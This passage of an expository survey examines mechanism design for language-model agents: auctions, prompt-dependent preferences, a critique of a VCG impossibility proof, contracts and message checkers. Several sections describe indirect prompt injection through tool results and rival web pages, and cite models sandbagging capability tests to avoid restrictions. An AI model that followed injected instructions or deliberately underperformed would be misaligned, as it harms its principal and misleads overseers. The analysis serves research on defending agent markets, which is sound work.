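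All five models ran with reasoning turned off, and the researchers read each model's choices from the probabilities of the first word. The results may therefore overstate how unstable preferences are in agents that reason before they act. The options in moral dilemmas may also be harder to rank than couriers.

Framing also changes how models divide money. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied games in which one player divides a sum between itself and another. Most models favoured equal splits, but prompts that hid the social setting led them to keep more. A principal whose agent bargains over a price could gain or lose from that difference without having asked the agent to split evenly or to keep more.

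### Preferences relative to instructions

Most of these experiments test what a model prefers when nobody has given it a goal, but an agent in a market usually has one. Goldstein and Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), argue that a model's preferences have to be interpreted relative to its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues cite this argument and apply it to their own analysis, using the example of an AI told to make a million dollars.

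Goldstein and Lederman call their paper an interpretationist guide. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to language models that invent a name and then use it consistently. This behaviour is easier to explain by an intention than by the details of the network.

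On the instruction-relative view, a model that bids 90 under A's prompt and 65 under B's is consistent, because the same disposition to pursue the goal in its prompt explains both bids. Mechanism design can already represent this, since a prompt that states a valuation sets the player's type. Prompt-dependence alone therefore does not invalidate a theorem, provided the prompt stays the same from the bid to the outcome.

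Zhou and Ackerman's main experiment fits this view. They had models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model in the prompt that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. With the outcome held fixed, they preferred the work done when the prompt directly urged the model to do well 76.8% of the time.

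The models did react to some consequences. When the sponsor's cause was clearly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Still, the results suggest that a payment in an auction motivates an agent because the agent is prompted to maximize profit. A designer can't count on an outcome to motivate a model just because the model ranks it highly.

The instruction-relative view has limits. It doesn't justify the reversals that Wasson and colleagues found, because the order in which two stories appear is not an instruction. Instructions also rarely settle every trade-off. When a prompt gives an exact valuation, such as 90, the model has no trade-off to settle, and the newer models in the auction experiments bid such valuations almost exactly. But when a prompt asks for "a good courier at a fair price", the model has to weigh speed against cost using its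 own unstable ranking.

### A claimed impossibility theorem for VCG

Theorem 5.2 of *The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis, states that whenever two or more agents have preferences that depend on their prompts, there is some assignment of prompts under which honest reporting is not a dominant strategy for at least one of them.

The proof takes an agent that prefers outcome *a* to *a*′ under its actual prompt and *a*′ to *a* under another one. It then argues that the agent can gain by reporting the valuations it would have had under the other prompt. But the proof charges agent *i*

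Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*) − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*),

which is the VCG payment with its sign reversed. In the slot auction, this formula would give A a payment of 0 − 65 = −65, so the operator would pay A 65 cents to take the slot.

Suppose the agent values *a* at 10 and *a*′ at 4 under its actual prompt, but would value them at 2 and 12 under the other prompt. The others together value *a* at 7 and *a*′ at 0, so without the agent they would get *a*, worth 7 to them. An honest report leads to *a*, because 10 + 7 is more than 4 + 0. If the agent falsely reports the values it would have under the other prompt, the result is *a*′, because 12 + 0 is more than 2 + 7.

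| | Honest report, outcome *a* | False report, outcome *a*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 10 | 4 |
| VCG payment | 7 − 7 = 0 | 7 − 0 = 7 |
| Utility under VCG | 10 | −3 |
| Payment with the sign reversed | 0 | −7 |
| Utility with the sign reversed | 10 | 11 |

The false report pays only when the sign is wrong. To see this in general, let *D* = *v*ᵢ(*a*) − *v*ᵢ(*a*′) be the amount by which the agent prefers *a*, and let α be the amount by which the others together prefer it. Under the actual VCG rule, switching to the false report changes the agent's utility by

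[*v*ᵢ(*a*′) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*′)] − [*v*ᵢ(*a*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*a*)] = −(*D* + α).

The mechanism chose *a* after honest reports because *a* had the highest total value, so *D* + α ≥ 0 and the agent never gains from the false report. With the reversed sign, the change in the thesis is α − *D*, which is positive in its example because α is larger than *D*. Under the correct rule, the agent in that example loses *D* + α, or 13, by reporting falsely.

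The proof uses the second prompt only to supply a false report, and any false report with the same effect would do. If the proof were valid, it would therefore also refute VCG for bidders whose preferences never change. Honest reporting is provably dominant for those bidders, which is another reason the proof must be wrong.

The thesis recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as the remedy. In these mechanisms, the worst result of honest play is at least as good as the best result of a deviation. Honest play is therefore at least as good in each particular case, so every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof. If prompt-dependence made it impossible for honesty to be a dominant strategy, this remedy would fail too.

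The thesis also holds VCG to a stricter standard than the remedy, requiring exact dominance from VCG but allowing the remedy a failure rate of ε₁ + ε₂. Here ε₁ is the rate of ordinary strategic mistakes, and ε₂ is the chance that a change of prompt reverses the agent's ranking. The thesis estimates these at 13.8% and 1.9% for GPT-4, which would make ordinary mistakes much more common than reversals. Those mistakes are a good reason to consider a clock auction, which reduced bidding errors in the experiments on auction formats, but they don't support an impossibility result.

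### Values that change after the bid

VCG can leave the winner with a loss and allocate the slot inefficiently when an agent's valuation changes between its report and the outcome. Suppose A values the slot at 90 cents, wins it and pays 65 cents, which is B's valuation. Before using the slot, A reads another tool's output and now values the slot at 50 cents. A has lost 15 cents by its new valuation, and social welfare is 50 cents, whereas giving the slot to B would have made it 65 cents.

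The theorem still holds, because 90 was the best bid for an agent that valued the slot at 90. But it guarantees nothing about a valuation the agent acquires later.

How much this matters depends on why the valuation changed. The tool may have returned relevant news, for example that the van A wanted to book is nearly full. Auctions can handle this ordinary kind of uncertainty. If A knows in advance that such news arrives a quarter of the time, its expected valuation is 3/4 × 90 + 1/4 × 50 = 80. It bids 80, wins and gains 15 on average. This is the best allocation of the slot given what was known at the time.

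Holding the auction after A has read the news would raise average welfare further, to 3/4 × 90 + 1/4 × 65 = 83.75, with A winning three-quarters of the time and B the rest. A principal can get some of this benefit by having its agent finish its research before bidding. That isn't always possible, since an agent sometimes buys a call to get the information that determines what the call was worth.

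If the tool's output contained nothing relevant and its gloomy wording alone lowered A's valuation, the new valuation is wrong. The slot is still worth 90 to A's principal, and the auction gave it to the right agent. Suppose agents can resell slots and A sells to B for 60. The resale raises welfare from 50 to 65 if the news was real, but lowers it from 90 to 65 if only the wording lowered A's valuation. A correction is hard to design because the operator sees the same transaction in both cases.

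A clock auction offers some protection, but only if the tool's output arrives while the price is still rising. An agent that learns at a price of 45 that the slot is worth only 50 can quit at 50, but it couldn't take back a sealed bid of 90.

The welfare bounds also require the agent's preferences to stay fixed. If a tool's output in round 40 changes what the agent is trying to minimize, the two totals used to calculate its regret each combine different quantities, so low regret no longer implies anything about welfare.

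### Text that changes another agent's values

In a market of agents that read text, one party can deliberately change another party's agent's valuation. Suppose B's principal publishes a web page that A's agent reads before the auction. The slot is still worth 90 to A's principal, but the page persuades A's agent that it is worth only 50. All three agents then bid their valuations truthfully.

| | Without the page | With the page |
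|---|---|---|
| Winner and price | A pays 65 | B pays 50 |
| Gain of A's principal | 25 | 0 |
| Gain of B's principal | 0 | 15 |
| Operator's revenue | 65 | 50 |
| Social welfare | 90 | 65 |

B's principal gains 15 cents and the others lose 40. The VCG proof fails here because it treats the best total that the others could get without player *i* as a constant. That total doesn't depend on player *i*'s report, but a web page can change it. VCG charges B for the loss it causes the others, but measures that loss by their bids, so B lowers its own bill by lowering A's valuation.

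Human bidders also read advertising, and auctions among people still work. A sensible buyer discounts a rival's claims, and an agent could do the same. But anyone with access to the model an agent runs on can privately test wordings until one works, as the program in the *ToolTweak* experiment did with tool descriptions. If many agents run on that model, one successful text may change all their valuations at once.

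### Instructions hidden in tool results

Outside text can also replace an agent's goal, an attack security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. An attacker puts an instruction where an agent is likely to read it, such as in a product review, a shared document or the output of the attacker's own tool. When the agent is doing an ordinary task for its principal and calls a tool that returns this text, the attacker's instruction enters the model's context along with the principal's.

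The formatting of the context shows which passages came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's instructions priority. But this training only makes the model tend to do so, and the model processes both kinds of text in the same way. If it treats the attacker's sentence as part of its task, its next tool call serves the attacker while using the principal's account, money and permissions. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the principal's systems. The instruction can also spread if the agent repeats it in a message to another agent.

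A rule that agents must ignore every instruction in a tool result would make them ignore many legitimate ones, such as an error message's instruction to reformat a date or a booking page's instruction to fill in a certain form first. The agent has to judge whether following an instruction serves its principal's goal, and an attacker can write an instruction that falsely appears to serve it.

An agent that reads on a web page that a courier has gone out of business gains information without changing its goal, but an instruction on the page to use a particular courier whatever the price changes the goal itself. In game-theoretic terms, an attacker who writes such an instruction is a player whose actions include choosing another player's utility function. Truthful mechanisms don't protect against this, because they give an agent reason to report its valuation accurately even if that valuation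 came from an attacker.

Suppose a hidden instruction makes agent C act as if the slot were worth 100, although its principal values it at 40. C bids 100, beats A and pays 90. Its principal loses 50 cents, and social welfare falls from 90 to 40. The operator's revenue rises from 65 to 90. An operator that also supplies tools to the bidders therefore has a motive to plant such an instruction, and could do so without breaking any of the auction's rules.

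### Agents whose values differ from their principals'

An agent's valuations may be wrong from the start, even if nothing changes them later. An agent that misjudges what its principal wants will honestly report the wrong valuations, as the agents in Project Swap did when they traded books based on a short chat.

Training is another possible source of error. Zhou and Ackerman note that models' rankings often include preferences that their developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. A ranking like that could bias an agent's choice among foreign suppliers. It may not, since the rankings had no measurable effect on the quality of the models' work in their experiment, but the experiment didn't test choices between suppliers.

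The damage from wrong valuations has a limit when the errors are small. Let *V*(*x*) be the total value of outcome *x* to the principals and *W*(*x*) the total that their agents report. Suppose the two totals never differ by more than δ. If *y* is the outcome that VCG selects and *x* is the best one for the principals, then *W*(*y*) ≥ *W*(*x*), and so

*V*(*x*) − *V*(*y*) ≤ [*W*(*x*) + δ] − [*W*(*y*) − δ] ≤ 2δ.

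The principals therefore lose at most twice the largest error in the total. In the slot auction, if A's agent bids 12 cents too little and B's agent bids 12 cents too much, A still wins, 78 cents to 77. If both errors are 13 cents, B wins, 78 to 77, and the principals lose 25 cents in total, just under the limit of 26.

The same limit applies if a valuation changed after the bid or a rival's text lowered it, as long as *V* stands for the values that should have counted. A principal can test its agent by describing the same slot in several ways, keeping the facts the same, and measuring how far the bid moves. A spread of 5 cents would rarely matter in an auction where the two highest valuations are 25 cents apart, but it could often change the winner where they are 3 cents apart.

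Such a test measures only how the agent responds to the wordings the principal tries. An attacker looks for the wording that changes the bid the most, and a successful hidden instruction can set the bid to any number the auction accepts.

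## Mechanisms for agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown

An auctioneer doesn't know what the slot is worth to agent A, but it knows that A would rather pay less, and it allocates the slot itself. But a company that lets an agent shop, book and run code may not know what the agent's goals are or what it can do, and the agent carries out the actions itself. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by Bergemann and colleagues, extends mechanism design to this case. The preliminary version of September 2026 contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments.

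### Honesty and obedience

An agent's type in this framework has four parts:

- the actions it can take
- its utility for each action in each state of the world
- its beliefs about the state
- the information about the state that it will receive before it acts

The designer can't observe the agent's type but has beliefs about which types are likely. The designer announces rules, and the agent reports a type. The rules turn this report into a recommended plan and a reward for each possible action. The agent then learns something about the state, for example from a search, and acts to maximize its own utility plus the reward. The designer can prohibit an action by setting its reward to minus infinity.

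The report can be anything the agent does that affects its later treatment, such as its score on a test, its record during a trial period or a tool call it submits for approval.

An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't pass a test that requires an ability it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues therefore let an agent of type *t* report type *t̂* only if *t* can pass every test that *t̂* can pass. Claims about preferences are harder to check because an agent with harmful goals can behave well during a test.

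Because the agent acts after it reports, the rules must make it worthwhile both to report honestly and to follow the plan. If θ is the state, *a* the recommended action and *r* the reward, the condition is

E[*u*(*a*, θ) + *r*(*t*, *a*, θ)] ≥ E[*u*(*d*, θ) + *r*(*t̂*, *d*, θ)]

for every type *t̂* that *t* can report and every way of acting *d* that is open to *t*. The rules must therefore also deter an agent that lies and then ignores the plan, even if neither would pay on its own.

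The revelation principle from the bargaining theorem also holds here, extended to cover obedience as well as honesty. Any outcome that some set of rules can produce can also be produced by rules under which honesty and obedience are the best strategy, so the designer need only consider rules of that kind. The earlier argument carries over because an agent that can imitate another type could also have sent that type's messages under the original rules. The proof covers a single round of communication before the agent acts.

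### Two types and two actions

Suppose an agent receives an offer for a tool subscription and can either buy it or ask its principal. Half of all offers are good. To a careful agent, buying is worth 10 points more than asking when the offer is good and 4 points more when it is bad. The designer wants the agent to buy only good offers. Any reward for asking between 4 and 10 points, such as 5, achieves this.

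If the agent valued buying a bad offer at 12, perhaps because bad offers come with more exciting descriptions, no reward for not buying would work. The reward would have to be at least 12 to stop the agent from buying bad offers and at most 10 to let it buy good ones. The designer can't pay different amounts in the two cases, because it doesn't see which offers are good. One can check a plan by adding up what the agent would lose by swapping its two actions. The total must not be negative. It is 10 − 4 = 6 if the agent values buying a bad offer at 4, and 10 − 12 = −2 if it values buying one at 12. With more than two signals, the same test applies to every cycle of swaps.

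Suppose the agent might instead be reckless and value any purchase at 12. The designer wants a reckless agent to always ask. If the agent reports that it is reckless, the rules prohibit it from buying and pay it 10 for asking.

| What the reckless agent does | Its payoff |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly and asks | 10 |
| Claims to be careful and follows the careful agent's plan | 8.5 |
| Claims to be careful and always buys | 12 |

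The reckless agent gains only if it both lies and disobeys. Raising its reward for an honest report to 12 would remove the gain. But a careful agent expects only (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 from an honest report, so it would then claim to be reckless and collect the 12.

This requires a second test. Let *G*₁(2) be what type 1 gets if it claims to be type 2 and then acts in its own interest, before any lump sum the designer attaches to the report. The plan works for both types only if the designer can find rewards that pass the first test and also satisfy

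[*G*₁(1) − *G*₁(2)] + [*G*₂(2) − *G*₂(1)] ≥ 0.

With the careful agent as type 1, the sum is (7.5 − 0) + (0 − 12) = −4.5. Even if the careful agent's reward for asking is 10, the highest workable value, the sum is only −2, so no rewards can produce the plan. Bergemann and colleagues call this pair of tests *nested cyclical monotonicity*. The test on actions is nested inside the test on reports because the value of a false report includes the best disobedience that could follow it.

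The plan can still work if the agents have different abilities. If only the reckless agent can complete a difficult coding task, and an agent must complete it to report "reckless", the careful agent can't make that report. The designer can then pay the reckless agent 12 for asking without attracting the careful one. In general, the second test applies only to cycles in which each type can imitate the next. A computer can efficiently check any given plan against both tests, but finding the best plan is harder.

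### An agent that understates its ability

AI developers often test a model before deciding what to let it do, which can give a capable model a reason to do badly. Safety researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models sandbagged after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Suppose a coding agent has to decide how many files to change in a cleanup. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the agent can work it out but the principal can't. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the right number and the number of files changed. The agent prefers to change *b* more files than the right number, and it can handle at most *c* files. After the test, the principal sets an upper limit on how many files the agent may change.

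If the principal knew *b* and *c*, the best limit would be 100 − *b*, or *c* if *c* is lower. A limit *L* binds whenever the right number is between *L* − *b* and 100, and the right number in those cases averages *L* exactly when *L* = 100 − *b*. A more biased agent should therefore get a lower limit. The table gives two situations, each with a weaker and a stronger agent.

| | Ability | Bias | Best limit if known |
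|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents are less biased: weaker agent | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Abler agents are less biased: stronger agent | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Abler agents are more biased: weaker agent | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Abler agents are more biased: stronger agent | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When more capable agents are less biased, the principal does as well as if it knew both types. The weaker agent can't pass the test, and the stronger agent has no reason to fail it, because failing would tighten its limit from 90 to 50.

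When more capable agents are more biased, the more capable agent can raise its limit from 50 to 70 by deliberately failing the test. The principal can't let the limit fall as the score rises, so its best choice is one limit for everyone, which makes the test useless. If both agents are equally likely, that limit is about 64, and the average loss is 15% higher than if the principal knew which agent it had. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for any continuous range of abilities. If bias first rises and then falls with ability, the best rule gives the same limit to a range of agents of middling ability and a looser limit to the most capable.

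The paper relates its model to the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which make deployment depend on measured capability. It quotes Anthropic's policy as requiring stricter safeguards at higher levels. In the model, a limit that tightens as scores rise makes failing the test profitable.

The negative result, however, covers only rules that set limits. Suppose the principal could also pay enough for a high score to compensate the stronger agent for a limit of 50 instead of 70. The stronger agent would then reveal itself, and the weaker one couldn't fake the score. The general theorem allows this because only the stronger agent can imitate the other, so no cycle forms. Testing is therefore useless here only if the principal can't offer a reward that the agent values.

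### Scoring agents on their reports about each other

When several agents have related information, a principal can check their reports against each other without knowing the truth. Suppose two agents each test the same tool, which works with probability 1/2. If it works, both tests succeed. If it doesn't, exactly one test, chosen at random, succeeds. The principal wants both agents to adopt the tool only if it works, but each agent gains 1 point by adopting it whether or not it works.

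An agent whose test succeeded believes that the other's test succeeded with probability 2/3. An agent whose test failed knows that the other's succeeded. Each report therefore implies a forecast of the other agent's report, and the designer can score that forecast. If β is the forecast and *k* is what the other agent actually reports, the score is

2β(*k*) − Σⱼ β(*j*)².

| | Other reports success | Other reports failure |
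|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports failure | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent whose test succeeded expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from an honest report and 1/3 from a false one. An agent whose test failed expects 1 from an honest report and 7/9 from a false one. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The designer then deducts 1 point for adoption, which cancels the agents' preference for it, and prohibits every action except the one the reports indicate.

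This extends to agents with different hidden preferences. An agent could gain by misreporting its preferences, because the deduction depends on its report. Let *M* be the most it could gain this way and δ the smallest amount by which a false report lowers its expected score. Multiplying all scores by at least *M*/δ makes honesty the best choice. For example, if *M* is 1 and δ is 2/9, a factor of 4.5 is enough. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the designer can obtain any feasible behaviour from the agents.

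Such a strong result requires each type of agent to hold different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer must know which beliefs go with which type. The designer can't distinguish two agents that expect the same of others but want different things. The designer must also be able to give rewards of any size at no cost.

The theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. Suppose one agent always reports failure and the other always reports success, whatever their tests showed. Switching would lower the first agent's score from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1, so this is an equilibrium too. The agents then never adopt the tool, which is the wrong decision half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to find rules that exclude unwanted equilibria, including collusion.

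There is some evidence that peer scoring can work with language models. Bergemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive. The experiment used the scores to choose examples for further training rather than to offer a deployed agent a reward.

### Rewards that make agents compete

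A designer can also use one agent's bias to counter another's. Suppose two agents know a quantity θ, such as the number of tool calls a project will need, but the principal doesn't. Each agent submits an estimate of θ. Agent 1 prefers an estimate that is 10 too high, and agent 2 prefers one that is 10 too low. The principal knows that their biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which agent prefers the higher estimate.

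If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the estimates, the general formula of Bergemann and colleagues reduces in this case to giving both agents the reward

−½(1/η − 1)(*a*₂ − *a*₁)².

This penalizes disagreement, and the principal chooses η between 0 and 1. In the only equilibrium, the estimates are θ + 10η and θ − 10η. With η = 1 there is no penalty and each agent is off by 10, while with η = 0.01 each is off by 0.1. The agents move towards each other to reduce the penalty, and because they start equally far from the truth on opposite sides, their estimates end up close to it.

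Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two agents who both preferred an estimate 10 too high would agree on θ + 10 and incur no penalty. If agent 2's bias were −4 instead of −10, both would end up about 3 too high. The general version can correct for unequal biases only if the designer knows a curve that gives one agent's bias from the other's. The agents' remaining disagreement then shows how large both biases are, and the reward corrects each agent accordingly.

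The curve must slope downwards, so nonzero biases have opposite signs. Two agents that run on the same model may well be biased in the same direction, in which case this scheme would not apply. Bergemann and colleagues describe the case of biases not linked by such a curve as an open problem.

### An auction for agents that can rank only some outcomes

All of these applications give each agent a complete utility function. Dütting and colleagues require less in their auction for text written by language models. Two advertisers, such as an airline and a resort, each supply a model that would write their preferred advertisement. At each step, both models give probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The auction blends these probabilities according to the advertisers' bids, draws a token and repeats.

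The auction assumes that an advertiser prefers one blend to another only when, for every word, the preferred blend's probability is at least as close to the advertiser's own as the other blend's is, and both are on the same side of it. The model in the earlier example gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so a blend of 0.7 and 0.3 is better than one of 0.8 and 0.2. Many other pairs of blends remain unranked.

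This partial order is enough to state two reasonable requirements. An advertiser should pay more if and only if it gets a better blend, and whether a higher bid improves the blend should not depend on the other bids. Dütting and colleagues prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent to one in which a higher bid never gives the bidder a worse blend.

Averaging the models' probabilities, weighted by bids, passes this test, but averaging their logarithms does not. Suppose two advertisers want three words to have probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). With equal bids, the logarithmic method gives the first word a probability of 5/9, although both advertisers want 1/2. Either advertiser could bring that probability closer to 1/2 by lowering its bid.

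The plain average also allows a version of the second-price rule. Suppose the airline wants the word "fly" with probability 0.8 and the resort wants it with probability 0.2. The airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, so the average, weighted by bids, gives "fly" a probability of 0.65. The auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "fly" if the number is below 0.65. If the number is 0.5, the airline pays 1, because a bid of 1 would have been just enough to raise the probability to 0.5. If the number is below 0.2, the airline pays nothing, since "fly" would have appeared even without its bid.

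The partial order applies to single words, but advertisers care about the finished text. In a demonstration with two invented competitors, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort, equal bids under plain averaging produced an advertisement for a "Gamma Resort", which belonged to neither. Each step was consistent with the order, but the result was of little use to either bidder.

The auction also takes each advertiser's model as given. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, point out this assumption and study participants that have both their own preferences and private information about what users want. They prove that payments based only on participants' reports can't always produce an efficient outcome here. They instead base VCG payments partly on later data, such as clicks. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the data reveal the facts completely, and approximately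 an equilibrium if there is enough data of lower quality. A market for tools of uncertain quality could use measured success rates in this way, although each participant would again need a definite utility function.

### Paying an agent a share of its output

Language-model agents sometimes find methods their designers never thought of, and a payment rule that works for the known methods may then fail. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows only some of the actions an agent can take and judges each contract by its worst possible result. He found that, under very general conditions, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of its output.

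*Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (2023) illustrates the argument with an agent that keeps a quarter of its output. Suppose the principal knows a method that would earn this agent 1,000 after its costs. The agent will use another method only if it earns at least as much. Costs can't be negative, so the agent's quarter of the output must be worth at least 1,000 and the principal's three-quarters at least 3,000, even if the principal knows nothing about the method the agent uses.

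If the agent's share is α, the principal receives at least (1 − α)/α times what the agent can secure for itself. Novikov attributes the result to this link between their payoffs, which ensures that an unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal.

The choice of α involves a trade-off. Suppose a known method produces output worth *y* at a cost *k* to the agent. It earns the agent α*y* − *k*, so the principal's guaranteed minimum is

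(1 − α)/α × (α*y* − *k*) = (1 − α)(*y* − *k*/α).

When the principal pays the agent a share α of the output's value, the principal's guaranteed payoff is highest at α = √(*k*/*y*), where *y* is the value of the output from the agent's known method and *k* is what that method costs the agent. If a forecast is worth 100 cents and costs the agent 25 cents to produce, the best share is 1/2. The agent earns 25 cents from the known method after costs, and the principal gets at least 25 cents whatever else the agent can do.

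A flat fee protects the principal less than equal shares do. Suppose the principal pays 50 cents for any forecast worth at least 40. With the known method, the agent earns 25 and the principal keeps 50, the same as with equal shares. But if the agent discovers a free shortcut that produces a forecast worth 40, it can collect the fee of 50 while the principal loses 10. With equal shares, the shortcut would earn the agent only 20, so it would keep using the known method.

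The guarantee requires the principal to know at least one action the agent can take. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), no guarantee is possible if the principal knows nothing about what the agent can do. Carroll's result also covers only contracts without randomness, but *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) shows that the best contract is still linear if the principal may draw the agent's share at random. According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), linear contracts are also best when the principal knows each action's cost and average output but not how much the output varies.

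The token auction doesn't require a complete ranking of outcomes, but its designer must know each agent's model. The contract works with unknown actions, but it assumes that the agent wants money, is indifferent to risk and has no other stake in what it does. These assumptions may fit a company that sells an agent's services better than they fit the agent itself. The principal must also be able to measure the output's true value. If the agent can make a poor forecast look valuable, paying it a share of the apparent value rewards the deception.

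### Can an agent's preferences be unknown but fixed?

The framework for unknown types allows the agent's utility function to be unknown, but the function must stay the same from the report to the action. New information may change what the agent believes about an offer, but not how much it wants to buy in a given state of the world. In the subscription example, a careful agent values buying a bad offer at 4, so a reward of 5 for asking stops it from buying. If the seller's text raises that value to 6 after the rules are in place, the agent will buy bad offers.

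A designer could try to include such changes by treating the text as part of the state of the world, so that the agent's utility depends on what it reads. But the designer would need beliefs about how every type reacts to every text that might appear. The theory would also treat the agent as if it planned ahead for values it will acquire only after reading, which is an odd description of an agent misled by a web page.

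Bergemann and colleagues compare their approach to the economics of auctions, which can explain bids without explaining how a brain produces them. They write that an AI system's preferences can be understood literally as what training has reinforced, as a compact description of consistent choices, or as a standard of coherence that commercial pressure pushes systems towards. The results can be read as conditional on the instructions in the agent's prompt.

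Like the auction theorems, this reading works only while the prompt stays the same, so it does not help with text that someone else adds after the report. Economic pressure doesn't clearly solve that problem either, because reading a tool's output can move an agent from one consistent set of choices to another.

### Rewards the agent cares about, and a designer who keeps to the rules

It is also unclear what could serve as a reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that an incentive counts only if it enters the agent's decision. In 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But better resources help an agent whether or not it wants them, so this improvement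 is not evidence that the agent responded to an incentive. The earlier finding that models worked no better for causes they ranked highly is another reason to be unsure what would work as a reward.

A prohibition is more dependable because software can block an action whatever the agent's preferences. The file limits need only prohibitions, and no extra reward for honesty is necessary if more capable agents are less biased. But peer scoring and the penalty for disagreement depend on agents trying to earn points.

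Rewards affect behaviour during training. Bergemann and colleagues note that repeated selection can produce strategic-looking behaviour even in a system that doesn't understand its situation. But training changes an agent's tendencies, whereas the theory assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same when a reward is added. A penalty for disagreement might teach two agents to be accurate or to copy each other.

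Finally, the principal must keep its promises. This is easy when abler agents are less biased, because the rules promise each agent the same limit that the principal would choose after seeing the score. When abler agents are more biased, the principal has to ignore the score and leave the limit at 64, even if the test reveals a strong agent that the principal would rather hold to 50. An agent that expects the principal to break this promise has a reason to fail the test. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer commits to its rules, and they leave for future work the case where the designer revises them after seeing what agents do.

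## Rules enforced by code, and strategies computed by tools

A principal that might later break its own rules can put them in a program that it can't change once the agents have reported. Software can also check agents' messages, hold their deposits or work out their best moves. Using software for any of these jobs makes part of a guarantee depend on code that people can inspect and sometimes prove correct, rather than on the language model, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

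### A checker between two agents

Albayaydh and Zhao designed a checker that sits between two agents and inspects every A2A message before delivery. In their bargaining protocol, an agent can make an offer, accept one or leave. Each offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody can move the deadline. The checker returns an illegal message to its sender with an error. It delivers a legal message that looks like a mistake but flags it, for example when an offer is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one. (Ordinary concessions look the same.)

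They tested the checker on a trade in which the fair-looking deal is wasteful. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods, here called storage and bandwidth. Agent 1 values a unit of storage at 2 points and a unit of bandwidth at 1, and agent 2 values them the other way round. If agent 1 gets *s* units of storage and *w* of bandwidth, the total value is

(2*s* + *w*) + (100 − *s*) + 2(100 − *w*) = 300 + *s* − *w*.

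The best deal gives agent 1 all the storage and agent 2 all the bandwidth, for a total of 400. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% efficiency.

The two agents negotiated in free text, in the required message format, or in that format with the checker on. Each condition had 30 trials, and both agents in a trial ran on the same model.

| Model and condition | Trials with a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation (points) |
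|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, format and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, free text | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, format and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The 90% figure is too low, because Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed transcripts and found that two contained real agreements their software had missed, in one case because the word "ACCEPT" wasn't on its own line. The format therefore made the smaller model's agreements readable by a program more than it helped the model agree. That is still useful, since a booking system can't carry out a deal it doesn't detect.

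The checker roughly halved the spread of results for the smaller model. Albayaydh and Zhao say that this effect replicated in Scout, but the spread there fell from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be chance with 30 trials. The changes in average efficiency, up 2.4 points for one model and down 0.7 for the other, are also too small to count as evidence.

Most deals stayed close to an even split. With the valuations above, an efficiency of 78% means agent 1 gets about 56 units of storage and 44 of bandwidth. This is a rough estimate because the benchmark also includes versions with other valuations. The checker couldn't point the agents to a better trade, because an even split breaks no rule.

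A legal message can also be a lie. Suppose agent 1 falsely writes that it values both goods equally, and asks for all the storage and 20 units of bandwidth. Agent 2 accepts, because this gives it 160 points and an even split would give it 150. Agent 1 gets 220 points instead of the 200 it would get from the deal with the highest total, and the total falls to 380. The checker accepts every message because each has the right fields and arrives in turn. In an auction, the same kind of checker would accept a bid of 75 from an agent that values the slot at 90.

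The rules may also be wrong. Under one published rule, the shares the two agents claim in their latest offers can't add up to more than 100% of any good. Taken literally, this would let the first agent claim everything, because the checker would then reject any counteroffer in which the second agent claimed anything. The paper omits the checker's code, so it is unclear whether the experiment applied the rule this way.

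The auction protocol also has a gap. Each bidder sends its bid with a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which prevents anyone from changing the bid later. But the operator sees the bid immediately, so it can still invent a rival bid of 89 after reading A's bid of 90. To prevent this, bidders would have to send only the fingerprint until bidding closed, and lose a deposit if they never revealed their bid.

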